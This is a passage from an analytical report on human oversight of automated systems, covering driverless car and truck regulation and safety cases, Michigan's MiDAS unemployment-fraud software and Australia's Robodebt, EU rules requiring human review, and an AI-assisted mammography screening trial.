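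The California DMV must normally give a company 30 days' written notice before suspending its permit, but it can suspend the permit immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force in the meantime. To have a restriction lifted, a company must submit data describing how it has corrected the problem. The rules do not require a set number of test miles or successful encounters. If the DMV accepts another software update and a few weeks without incident, what happened between July and November may happen again. Records of how the cars handled many different closures, including ones set up on a test track, would be better evidence.

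The DMV may also have trouble detecting the next problem. The regular reports that companies must file after deployment cover collisions, stuck cars, system failures and miles driven. A car that drives through a construction zone and leaves without hitting anything doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The DMV may hear of it only if a worker complains, an officer issues a notice or someone posts a video. It can order a company to identify every similar incident, but only once it knows what kind of incident to ask about.

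### Britain's standard and America's missing pedals

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than Waymo's benchmark, the average driver. But nobody has crash rates for careful drivers alone, so regulators will probably have to judge how a car handles particular situations, as Waymo does in its collision avoidance tests.

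The Act also makes a company responsible for how its vehicle drives, and requires a licensed operator for journeys with no responsible person on board. It makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Under such a law, Cruise could have been prosecuted for its silence about the dragging alone. In 2025 the government said it would bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how strictly regulators will apply it.

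In the United States, states decide who may drive on their roads, and the federal government sets standards for how makers build vehicles. Many of those standards assumed that every car had a human driver. NHTSA changed its crash-protection rules in 2022 to allow for automated vehicles without steering wheels, and has since proposed allowing them without brake pedals. The argument for the change is reasonable, since controls that nobody is supposed to use add cost and take up space, and a passenger could grab the wheel and cause a crash.

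Removing the controls, as Tesla has done in the Cybercab, makes it harder to bring back a supervisor. California can order a company to put a test driver in its cars, but its rules define a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who can take over immediately, and a car without a steering wheel or pedals has no such seat. Waymo could return specialists to the freeway within days because its cars still have steering wheels. If the DMV found a similar fault in the Cybercab, it could keep the car off certain roads or reduce the fleet, but it could not quickly put a test driver in it.

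## Driverless trucks: deciding by safety case

Waymo can compare its crashes with those of human drivers because its cars have driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Companies that automate long-distance trucks have driven far fewer miles without a driver, so they decide whether to remove drivers mainly by safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Waymo writes safety cases too, but it can now check their conclusions against its crash record.

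### Small fleets and severe crashes

Crashes involving heavy trucks killed 5,472 people in the United States in 2023, according to a federal estimate cited by Kodiak AI, a Californian company that automates trucks. American trucks drive roughly 330 billion miles a year, so the death rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 180 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than ordinary trucks. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora, Kodiak's main American rival, had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026. Ordinary truck drivers would have a 99% chance of covering that distance without a death.

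Kodiak plans to start on the highway with five trucks on a 219-mile route. If each made one round trip a day, together they would take about 225 years to drive 180 million miles. Injury crashes are more common, at very roughly one per three million truck miles, but the five trucks would still need more than ten years to show that they have such crashes no more often than human drivers do.

Keeping an observer in the cab for that long would remove most of the financial reason for automating the truck. At $30 an hour, the figure used earlier for a taxi's safety driver, an observer in a truck averaging 60 mph would cost 50 cents a mile. Aurora wants to charge carriers at least 85 cents a mile for its automation, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), so the observer would cost more than half of that minimum price.

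The formula from the start of the report roughly shows when that person would be worth the money. At $14 million per life, deaths in truck crashes cost about 23 cents a mile. Leaving injuries and damage aside, a supervisor who prevented every death would be worth 50 cents a mile only if the software alone were more than twice as deadly as human drivers. So before it has the crash record, a company needs good grounds for thinking that its software is not much worse than a human driver.

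### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use and divides it into smaller claims until each one can be tested. Britain made offshore oil companies write safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Aurora published its own safety case framework in 2021. Its top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and one of the five claims beneath it is that the vehicle stays acceptably safe when something breaks.

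The invented fragment below belongs to that branch. Its top claim is that a truck with nobody aboard is acceptably safe on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston in daylight and dry weather. The last column lists defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or its evidence irrelevant.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The software notices a failed sensor within half a second | Engineers unplug or cover each sensor on a test track and time the response | A dirty sensor keeps reporting plausible but wrong distances |
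| The remaining sensors see far enough for the truck to reach a stopping place | Test runs with each sensor disabled in turn | A power fault disables several sensors at once |
| The truck can always reach a stopping place | A survey of the shoulders along the route | Roadworks close the shoulder for five miles |
| The truck stays in its lane when a front tyre bursts at 65 mph | Engineers burst tyres on a track, with the trailer full and empty | All the tests were on a straight road, and the truck leaves its lane on a bend |
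| The truck notices a burst trailer tyre and stops | Tests with pressure sensors fitted to the trailer | A customer's trailer has no pressure sensors |

A human driver may see a shredded trailer tyre in the mirror, so a company that removes the driver needs another way to detect it. American rules also require a driver who has stopped to put out warning triangles within ten minutes. A truck with nobody aboard cannot do that, and in October 2025 the federal truck regulator allowed Aurora to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

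Dividing the argument up makes it possible to test for accidents that are too rare to count. Suppose that a sensor fails once in 10,000 hours of driving, and that after one failure in 1,000 the truck does not stop safely:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = one unsafe stop in 10 million hours

Showing this directly would take 30 million hours of driving without an unsafe stop, by the rule of three. Engineers can instead measure how often sensors fail in ordinary service and stage 3,000 sensor failures on a track or in simulation. If the truck stops safely every time, they have reasonable support for the second number, the chance that a sensor failure leads to an unsafe stop.

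Staged failures give a sound estimate only if they resemble real ones. Three thousand tests in clear air would not measure how well the truck stops in a dust storm. Suppose one real failure in ten happens in a dust storm, which also hides the shoulder, and the truck then fails to stop safely one time in twenty. The overall chance of an unsafe stop after a failure becomes 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.6%, almost six times the original estimate of 0.1%.

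### What UL 4600 asks for

The main standard for these arguments is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Philip Koopman, the critic of Waymo's remote assistance, led the drafting. A 2023 edition added material on heavy trucks.

UL 4600 lets a company choose its own safety claims and sets no maximum crash rate or required number of test miles. The company must work through long lists of hazards and common mistakes and explain why any it leaves out do not apply. The lists also cover matters beyond the software, such as maintenance. Someone independent of the people who wrote the safety case must assess it, though that person may work for the same company. After launch, the company must track measurements that would reveal a false assumption. No federal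 rule requires American truck companies to follow the standard.

### Aurora: a finished case and a person in the seat

In April 2025 Aurora declared its safety case for the Dallas–Houston route complete, and on 27 April it began hauling freight there without a driver. It had already carried customers' freight for about three million miles with people supervising. Texas required no permit at the time, whereas California now requires one for each step.

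Within three weeks, Aurora agreed to put a person back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for this because they contained prototype parts. An observer who had been riding in the back on some trips moved to the front. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident the truck did not need anyone in the driver's seat, and cited nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests.

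Unlike a safety driver, the observer would not operate the truck, Aurora said, and the software remained responsible for all the driving, including pulling over when necessary. Someone in that seat could presumably have grabbed the wheel or braked in an emergency, but Aurora's safety case did not rely on it. An inattentive observer would therefore not have removed a safeguard the company was counting on, whereas Vasquez's inattention in Tempe did.

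PACCAR may have doubted the evidence for its prototype parts, or it may have worried about being blamed for a crash. Either way, PACCAR knew those parts best, and it was not willing to rely on Aurora's judgment that the trucks could run with no one in the cab. A safety case for a truck has to cover its brakes and steering as well as its software, and Aurora depended on another company for much of that evidence.

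Aurora planned to drop the observer when it moved to a different truck, built with the manufacturer International. Lockridge (2026) reported the new trucks on 22 July 2026 in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, and 中财网 says they were first used commercially at the end of that month. It was therefore probably about fourteen months before Aurora's trucks again carried freight with nobody aboard. The date is uncertain because Aurora had also called its trucks driverless while an observer sat at the wheel.

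That also affects how much the company's driverless record can show. The 440,000 miles probably exclude supervised test driving, since Aurora had passed three million supervised miles by the launch, but an observer was in the driver's seat for nearly all of the 440,000 miles. If no observer ever touched the controls, the truck did all the driving itself. If some did, Aurora would have to replay those moments in simulation, as Waymo did.

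Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. At 500 miles a day each, they would cover 440,000 miles in less than five days. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to build 1,000 trucks a year. A rare fault that has not appeared in Aurora's driverless operation so far could then appear within weeks in many trucks running the same software.

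### Kodiak: from the oilfield to the highway

Kodiak first operated driverless trucks away from the highway. Since December 2024, its system has driven trucks for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas. By the end of September 2026, 37 trucks had completed about 58,000 paid hours with nobody in the cab, according to 中财网's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026).

Kodiak writes a separate safety case for each environment, and its highway case builds on the one it completed for the oilfield. Some of the evidence should carry over, such as how often a sensor fails after months of vibration and dust. Evidence about stopping is less useful, because the oilfield trucks drive slowly. A truck at 65 mph has more than ten times the kinetic energy it has at 20 mph, and it cannot safely stop in the lane of a busy interstate.

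The software has also changed since the first driverless hours. MarketBeat (2025) reports that one update cut the trucks' need for remote assistance by 53%. That is probably an improvement, but it makes the hours driven before the update weaker evidence about the current system.

Since late 2025, Kodiak has tracked its progress with an Autonomy Readiness Measure, the percentage of claims and evidence in its safety case that are "materially complete". Kodiak AI (2026) gives most of the later values, and the 96% value comes from the headline of 新浪汽车's *KODIAK AI有望年底推出无人驾驶长途运输服务，自动驾驶就绪度指标跃升至96%* (2026).

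| Date | Highway safety case complete |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 78% |
| February 2026 | 84% |
| April 2026 | 86% |
| End of July 2026 | 91% |
| End of August 2026 | 93% |
| Reported 6 October 2026 | 96% |
| End of October 2026 | 99% |

Kodiak has promised not to start driverless highway service until its safety case is complete. It plans to start by the end of 2026, carrying goods for IKEA on part of Interstate 45. It had not launched the service by 1 December, when *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) described the company as nearing its highway debut.

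In late September, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported that Kodiak's trucks were completing the Interstate 45 run without the safety observer taking control. This is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs. Even after 100 consecutive runs without a takeover, the trucks might still need one on as many as 3% of runs. At that rate, five driverless trucks each making a daily round trip would need a takeover about once every three days, with nobody in the cab to take control.

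### What 99% does not measure

The completion percentage of Kodiak's safety case measures how much of the planned work is finished, not how likely the truck is to be safe. Even when the case is 99% complete, the danger may lie in the unfinished work. In November, that work included safety assessments, verification of the primary and backup controls, validation of the simulations, and documentation, according to *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026). If a backup control did not work, the truck could be unsafe however many other claims were complete. If the simulation proved inaccurate, engineers would have to reopen finished claims that relied on it.

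Even a complete safety case can be wrong. If it depends on 100 independent claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A real truck has backups, so one false claim may not cause an accident, but finishing the case does not remove the doubt about its claims.

The measure can also reward a company for not looking for new problems. When engineers find a new hazard, they have to add claims to the case, which lowers the percentage until they finish the extra work. Kodiak's published figures only rise, and its chief executive, Don Burnette, said in September that the list of remaining work "continues to get shorter month after month". Perhaps Kodiak found the main hazards early, or finished other work faster than it added new items. An outsider cannot tell whether either happened from the percentage alone, but could if Kodiak also published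 how many hazards it had added each month.

Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) notes that the measure counts what Kodiak itself considers materially complete. The company had $114 million at the end of September and expected to spend $42 million to $44 million more than it earned in the following quarter. At that rate the money would last about eight months. The people who decide whether the last 1% is complete therefore work for a company that needs to launch soon, though this does not mean that Kodiak is marking unfinished work as finished.

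### The Nimrod

The classic criticism of safety cases arose from a military accident. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Escaping fuel had most probably touched a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years but failed to recognise how serious this danger was.

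*The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than thirty years, so writing its safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left over 40% of the listed hazards open and over 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. The review recommended shorter safety cases, written with the people who operate the equipment, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind authors to look for risks.

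Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the related objection that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe. A truck company is under even more pressure to find favorable evidence, because its safety case is the last obstacle before a launch it has promised to investors.

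Nobody can assume that a driverless highway truck is safe because it has operated for thirty years, as people did with the Nimrod. But Kodiak could become similarly complacent if it treats its long supervised record, or the record of its oilfield trucks, as proof that the highway system must be safe.

### Ways to test the argument

One remedy is for outsiders to assess the safety case. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly. An assessor therefore needs time, access to the evidence and the power to delay the launch. PACCAR was not Aurora's official assessor, but it knew the parts, had its own reputation to protect and could get Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat.

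Some outside assessments address only how a truck drives. Kodiak AI's *Kodiak’s Self-Driving Trucks Achieve Top Score in Nauto Driver Safety Evaluation* reports that Nauto, which monitors commercial drivers, gave Kodiak's system 98 out of 100, the joint highest score among more than 1,000 fleets. The score summarises driving events and behaviour. A high score suggests that the truck drives smoothly and carefully, but does not show what happens when its steering fails.

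Both truck companies also publish voluntary safety self-assessments. Interiano says Aurora bases its own on federal guidance. Kodiak released a new one on 1 December 2026, its first since 2020, when it had ten trucks, each with a safety driver. These documents help readers understand a company's approach, but the company chooses what to include.

Authors can also write down the strongest counter-arguments and assign people to look for more, as in the last column of the table. Kodiak uses a simulation tool called BreakPoint to search for potential risks. The method misses any counter-argument that the search doesn't find, but a counter-argument can be simple once somebody thinks of it. For example, Cruise designed its cars to pull out of traffic after a side impact, and the counter-argument was that a person might be trapped underneath the car.

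Monitoring after launch can catch mistakes that both the authors and the assessors missed. In the earlier example, the safety case assumed one sensor failure in 10,000 hours. If that rate were correct, fewer than one fleet in 250 would have five or more failures in its first 10,000 hours. Engineers who saw five could reopen the claim before any of the failures had caused a crash. A company can learn much more easily from sensor failures than from deaths, provided that it has decided in advance which results will make it put people back in the cabs.

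Kodiak's five highway trucks would need about nine months to drive 10,000 hours if each made one round trip a day at 60 mph. The company aims to have 200 driverless trucks across all its services by the end of 2027 and 5,000 by the end of 2029. If it adds highway trucks before those nine months are over, it will collect the evidence faster, but more people will share the road with the trucks if one of the assumptions is wrong.

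## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: accusations without a caseworker

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched software for finding unemployment fraud, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013 and let it decide fraud cases until August 2015. Staff later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from that period and reversed about 70%. These errors happened out of public view, whereas police officers, passengers and other drivers can see when an automated vehicle fails.

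### Why the agency automated its accusations

The agency was under pressure to catch more fraud with fewer people. State auditors estimated that missed fraud and mistakes had cost $260 million as claims surged in the recession (Michigan Public, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, 2011). In autumn 2012, budget cuts led the agency to lay off 450 workers, about a third of its staff (DeSantis, *Employers*, 2013). The new system's goals included more accurate data, better service and lower operating costs (OPEN MINDS, *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System*, 2017).

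Saving money was one motive for automation. Another was that staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which they saw as too harsh on claimants. CSG, one of the contractors, recommended automation for this reason, according to a federal judge's opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020), a lawsuit by five claimants. The opinion also gives the fullest account of how MiDAS worked.

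Michigan law counts an overpayment as fraud only if the claimant intentionally misled the agency, and the penalty could be four times the overpayment. An examiner who hesitated to call a mistake fraud was often applying the law correctly. This reluctance was a safeguard, but auditors looking for missed fraud considered it a fault. The agency had come to see it as an obstacle and was removing it.

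### From a wage report to a seized tax refund

MiDAS compared two sets of records. Claimants reported every two weeks whether they had worked, while employers reported wages for each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software divided the quarter's wages equally among its 13 weeks.

Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Spread evenly over all 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, which makes the claimant's eight truthful reports of earning nothing look false.

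Khadija Cole received benefits from March to June 2014. In February 2015, MiDAS flagged her earnings for the weeks from 5 April to 28 June. The agency later stated that she had earned $733.45 in each of those 13 weeks, which suggests that the figure came from the formula and not a payslip.

The software posted a questionnaire to Cole's online account and emailed her to check it. These emails did not mention fraud or eligibility. MiDAS went back over six years of claims, so many of the people it contacted had long since stopped receiving benefits and had little reason to log in. Others had chosen to receive letters, and the software kept sending mail to addresses from which the post office had already returned it.

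The questionnaire asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The software could not assess whether a person had meant to mislead anyone. It found fraud by default if the claimant did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post. It also found fraud if a claimant denied any intention to deceive but ticked "I needed the money", or ticked that somebody else had filed the claim. A victim of identity theft who answered truthfully could therefore be found to have committed fraud.

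Cole did not reply, and two weeks later the agency found that she had committed fraud. It demanded $362 for each of the 13 weeks, or $4,706, plus a penalty of four times that, $18,824. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment with interest at 1% a month, and if the claimant did not pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Cole testified that she first heard of the findings in summer 2016. She filed for bankruptcy that October. Over about two years, the agency took $5,983.71 from another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, from a tax refund and her wages.

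Neither woman was clearly innocent. Someone had logged in to Cole's account frequently, and both women later admitted fraud in settlements reached during their bankruptcies. But those admissions are weak evidence. Mendyk's settlement required her to pay $6,793.70, while the agency had been demanding more than $32,000, so admitting fraud was much cheaper than fighting and losing. MiDAS issued its fraud findings without collecting any information that could have settled whether either woman was guilty.

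### What the reviews found

The agency reviewed the findings in several batches, and the results vary with the batch.

| Review | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch decided by computer, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Cases with some staff involvement, interim count, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| All cases decided by computer, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| All cases referred to an investigator, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

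Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure, 93%. Michigan Building Trades, a trade union site, gives the underlying count as 20,965 of 22,427. The last two rows come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The proper comparison is between 85% and 44%, because both cover the whole period and come from the same review. If the 40,195 cases include the first 22,427, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest.

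The agency says that most people whose fraud findings were reversed had still received benefits they should not have had, but without intending fraud. Reviewers reversed other findings because nobody could show in which weeks a claimant had earned the wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in the interim count to averaging wages over a quarter. The US Department of Labor had disallowed that practice, so reviewers reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get. Some of the people they cleared may have been guilty, so the reversal rates measure how often the agency had accused someone of fraud without adequate evidence.

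### What the investigators added

Investigators probably handled different cases from those the system decided alone, so the difference in error rates doesn't show that they halved the rate. The Department of Labor reported that most of the automated findings it examined were based on an unreturned questionnaire, and the reviewers later overturned every finding based only on a failure to respond. Investigators may have seen more of the cases in which someone had supplied information.

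The 44% also leaves out the accusations that investigators dismissed, because it covers only cases in which they found fraud. Suppose 85 of every 100 cases sent to investigators were false, the same share as among the computer's findings, and they confirmed all 15 true ones. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, they must have confirmed about 12 false accusations and dismissed the other 73, a catch rate of 86%. If a much smaller share of the cases they received was false, they may have dismissed hardly any. The agency did not say how many cases investigators dismissed, so the actual catch rate is unknown.

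The line between automated cases and those involving an employee is uncertain. By the August 2017 count, the computer decided 64% of the cases. But according to the U.S. District Court, the agency also estimated that only about 14.8% of findings might have been fully automated. A case passed through several stages, and either an employee or the software could complete most of them. For one claimant, Hyon Pak, an employee typed in old handwritten answers and opened the file, and about four hours later the software closed it with a finding of fraud. Pak's case could fall into either group, depending on what counts as human involvement.

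Michelle Davison's case shows that human involvement could achieve little. Employees' names appear beside nearly every stage, an examiner swore that he had decided the case himself, and his manager approved the decision. But the agency had sent its questionnaire to an address where Davison probably no longer lived. In December 2014 she gave the agency a new address, a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and the next month it found her guilty of fraud. She eventually won an appeal.

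Examiners used the same decision rules as the software. An attentive examiner who followed them would also have treated silence as fraud, so automation complacency isn't needed to explain the 44%. In the earlier example of a person and a machine checking for hazards, the person was valuable because the two missed different things, but Michigan's examiners and software tended to make the same mistakes. They also relied on the same incomplete data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a fault in importing records that often caused the system to accuse people without all the information it needed.

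The agency's harshest rule, which treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud, may be older than the software. FAST, the company that built MiDAS, told the court that the agency had already applied this rule before FAST was involved, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022). If so, slow, reluctant staff had limited the harm from a bad rule, and automation mainly removed the limit on how many people the agency could accuse. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, a paper by James Eland, Steve Gray and Amy Ruark in a conference collection that opens with Gerdes (2016), reports that fraud accusations rose by 500% shortly after the launch.

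### Why the errors lasted so long

Michigan took 22 months to stop its software from deciding fraud cases, whereas California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Michigan was slower partly because the harm took longer to appear. A claimant might learn of an accusation only when a tax refund didn't arrive, long after the chance to appeal had passed.

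The harm was also spread across many people, who each saw one confusing letter and could easily assume it was an isolated mistake. Only the agency could see the pattern, but its records counted every false accusation as detected fraud, which made the errors look like success. A wrong accusation could also bring the agency income, unlike a crash, which costs a taxi company money. SBAM, a Michigan small business association, reports that the agency's fund of penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

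Those who did find out were often too poor to hire a lawyer. Of the roughly 67,700 fraud cases from the period, appeals resolved only 4,955, or 7%. There were still warnings. The backlog of all appeals awaiting a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016). Soon after the agency stopped automated decisions, staff rechecked 7,328 flagged cases that had been waiting for a judge and confirmed fraud in only 582, or 8% (FOX 17, 2015).

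The courts were also slow. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, four months before the agency stopped automating fraud decisions, and the agency settled in February 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists the terms, which include sending fraud findings by post as well as email and delaying collection during an appeal. By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million.

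A separate case in the state courts, *Bauserman*, sought compensation. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights if the law gave them no other remedy (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*, 2022). The state then agreed to pay $20 million. The settlement received final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after the software stopped deciding cases. About 3,000 people share the money (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), an average of about $6,700 each before legal fees. The agency had first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, and the judge acknowledged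 that the Supreme Court had limited whom the lawyers could represent (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024).

The *Cahoo* claimants did worse. In 2020 the judge refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, because MiDAS had failed different people in different ways. In 2023 an appeals court gave two of the agency's supervisors immunity. Its opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, notes that the state took the remaining claimants' money or refused them new benefits only months or years later, after they had had a chance to appeal. This delay, which had hidden the harm from claimants, became part of the supervisors' defence. The court ruled that no established law clearly forbade the questionnaires and notices, without deciding whether they were lawful.

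Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its welfare agency had long compared the fortnightly earnings people reported with their annual income in tax records, and staff normally investigated mismatches, asking employers for payslips if necessary. The government largely dropped that step under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt. Software averaged a year's income over 26 fortnights, and people had to disprove the resulting debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. By then it had wrongly pursued about 433,000 people for roughly A$1.76 billion. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 as "neither fair nor legal".

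### Laws that require a human

The obvious remedy is to require a person in every such decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are explicit consent, contracts that need such decisions, and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

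Article 22's weak point is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides. By that reasoning, Michigan could not have avoided Article 22 just by having an employee open a file.

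Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for these benefits systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

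Article 14 might not cover a system like MiDAS. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and MiDAS followed if-then rules of that kind. Article 22 applies to any automated processing, including software of this kind.

### Whether requiring a human helps

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiment with Chen, argues that such laws can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. Green concludes that people rarely perform the oversight these policies expect, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. The requirement then makes a faulty system look safe, so a government can adopt it more easily. It also shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the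 employee who approves its output, and that employee may take the blame, as Vasquez did in Arizona.

Michigan's experience supports much of this. Even the cases with an investigator had a 44% reversal rate, which would be intolerable in any system that punishes people. After August 2015, the agency required trained staff to decide every fraud case, and Michigan Legislature's *HB4982* (2016) added further requirements for notice and examination. But one critic told Metro Times that people were now applying many of the same abusive standards in place of the computer. In 2025, a judge approved a $55 million settlement with people who say that the same agency took back benefits without notice (Ferguson, 2025, *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal*).

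The reviews of 2016 and 2017 are evidence that people can correct an algorithm, because the agency's own staff reversed about 44,000 findings. They were working under different rules. The federal government had rejected the use of averaged wages, and reviewers no longer accepted a claimant's silence as proof of fraud and could contact claimants for more information. People can correct a system's mistakes if their employer lets them apply a better standard than the system does.

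*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an argument by Sterz and colleagues about what effective oversight requires. Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers need control over their own behaviour, for example by not being exhausted, and the motivation to do the job properly, as well as the two requirements given at the start, understanding and the power to intervene. Michigan's original examiners had little power to depart from the rules, and they could not tell from a quarterly wage total who had worked in which week. As for motivation, the agency had adopted automation partly to overcome the examiners' reluctance to accuse people.

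Checking every decision may not work either. Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the system's known weaknesses. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it would have missed most of Michigan's errors, because the system recorded fraud when a claimant did not reply, and nothing marked those cases as doubtful. The study recorded participants' opinions of the work and did not test which approach caught the most errors.

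Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a say. This would delay useful systems too, and an agency might produce the evidence as a formality, as BAE Systems did with the Nimrod's safety case. In Michigan, though, investigating just 20 automated findings at random would have been enough to expose the problem. If 85% of all such findings could not survive a proper investigation, the chance that most of the 20 would have held up is about one in 25,000.

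## Medicine: fewer readers of mammograms, fewer doctors checking prescriptions

Michigan let software decide fraud cases across the whole state at once, and rechecked the software's findings only after it stopped using it. Two medical projects have tested reducing human checks before doing so more widely. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or under a system in which software sent most scans to only one. In Utah, software began prescribing acne creams in October 2026 under an agreement that reduces doctors' checks as the number of patients grows.

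### Sorting mammograms by risk

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so that the second can catch cancers the first misses. But *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to sustain this easily. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. The work will probably grow, because guidelines now also recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies.

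The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested a way to save much of that work. Software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

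*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. The table also includes group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection and workload figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

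| Outcome | AI-sorted reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got the all-clear (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | |

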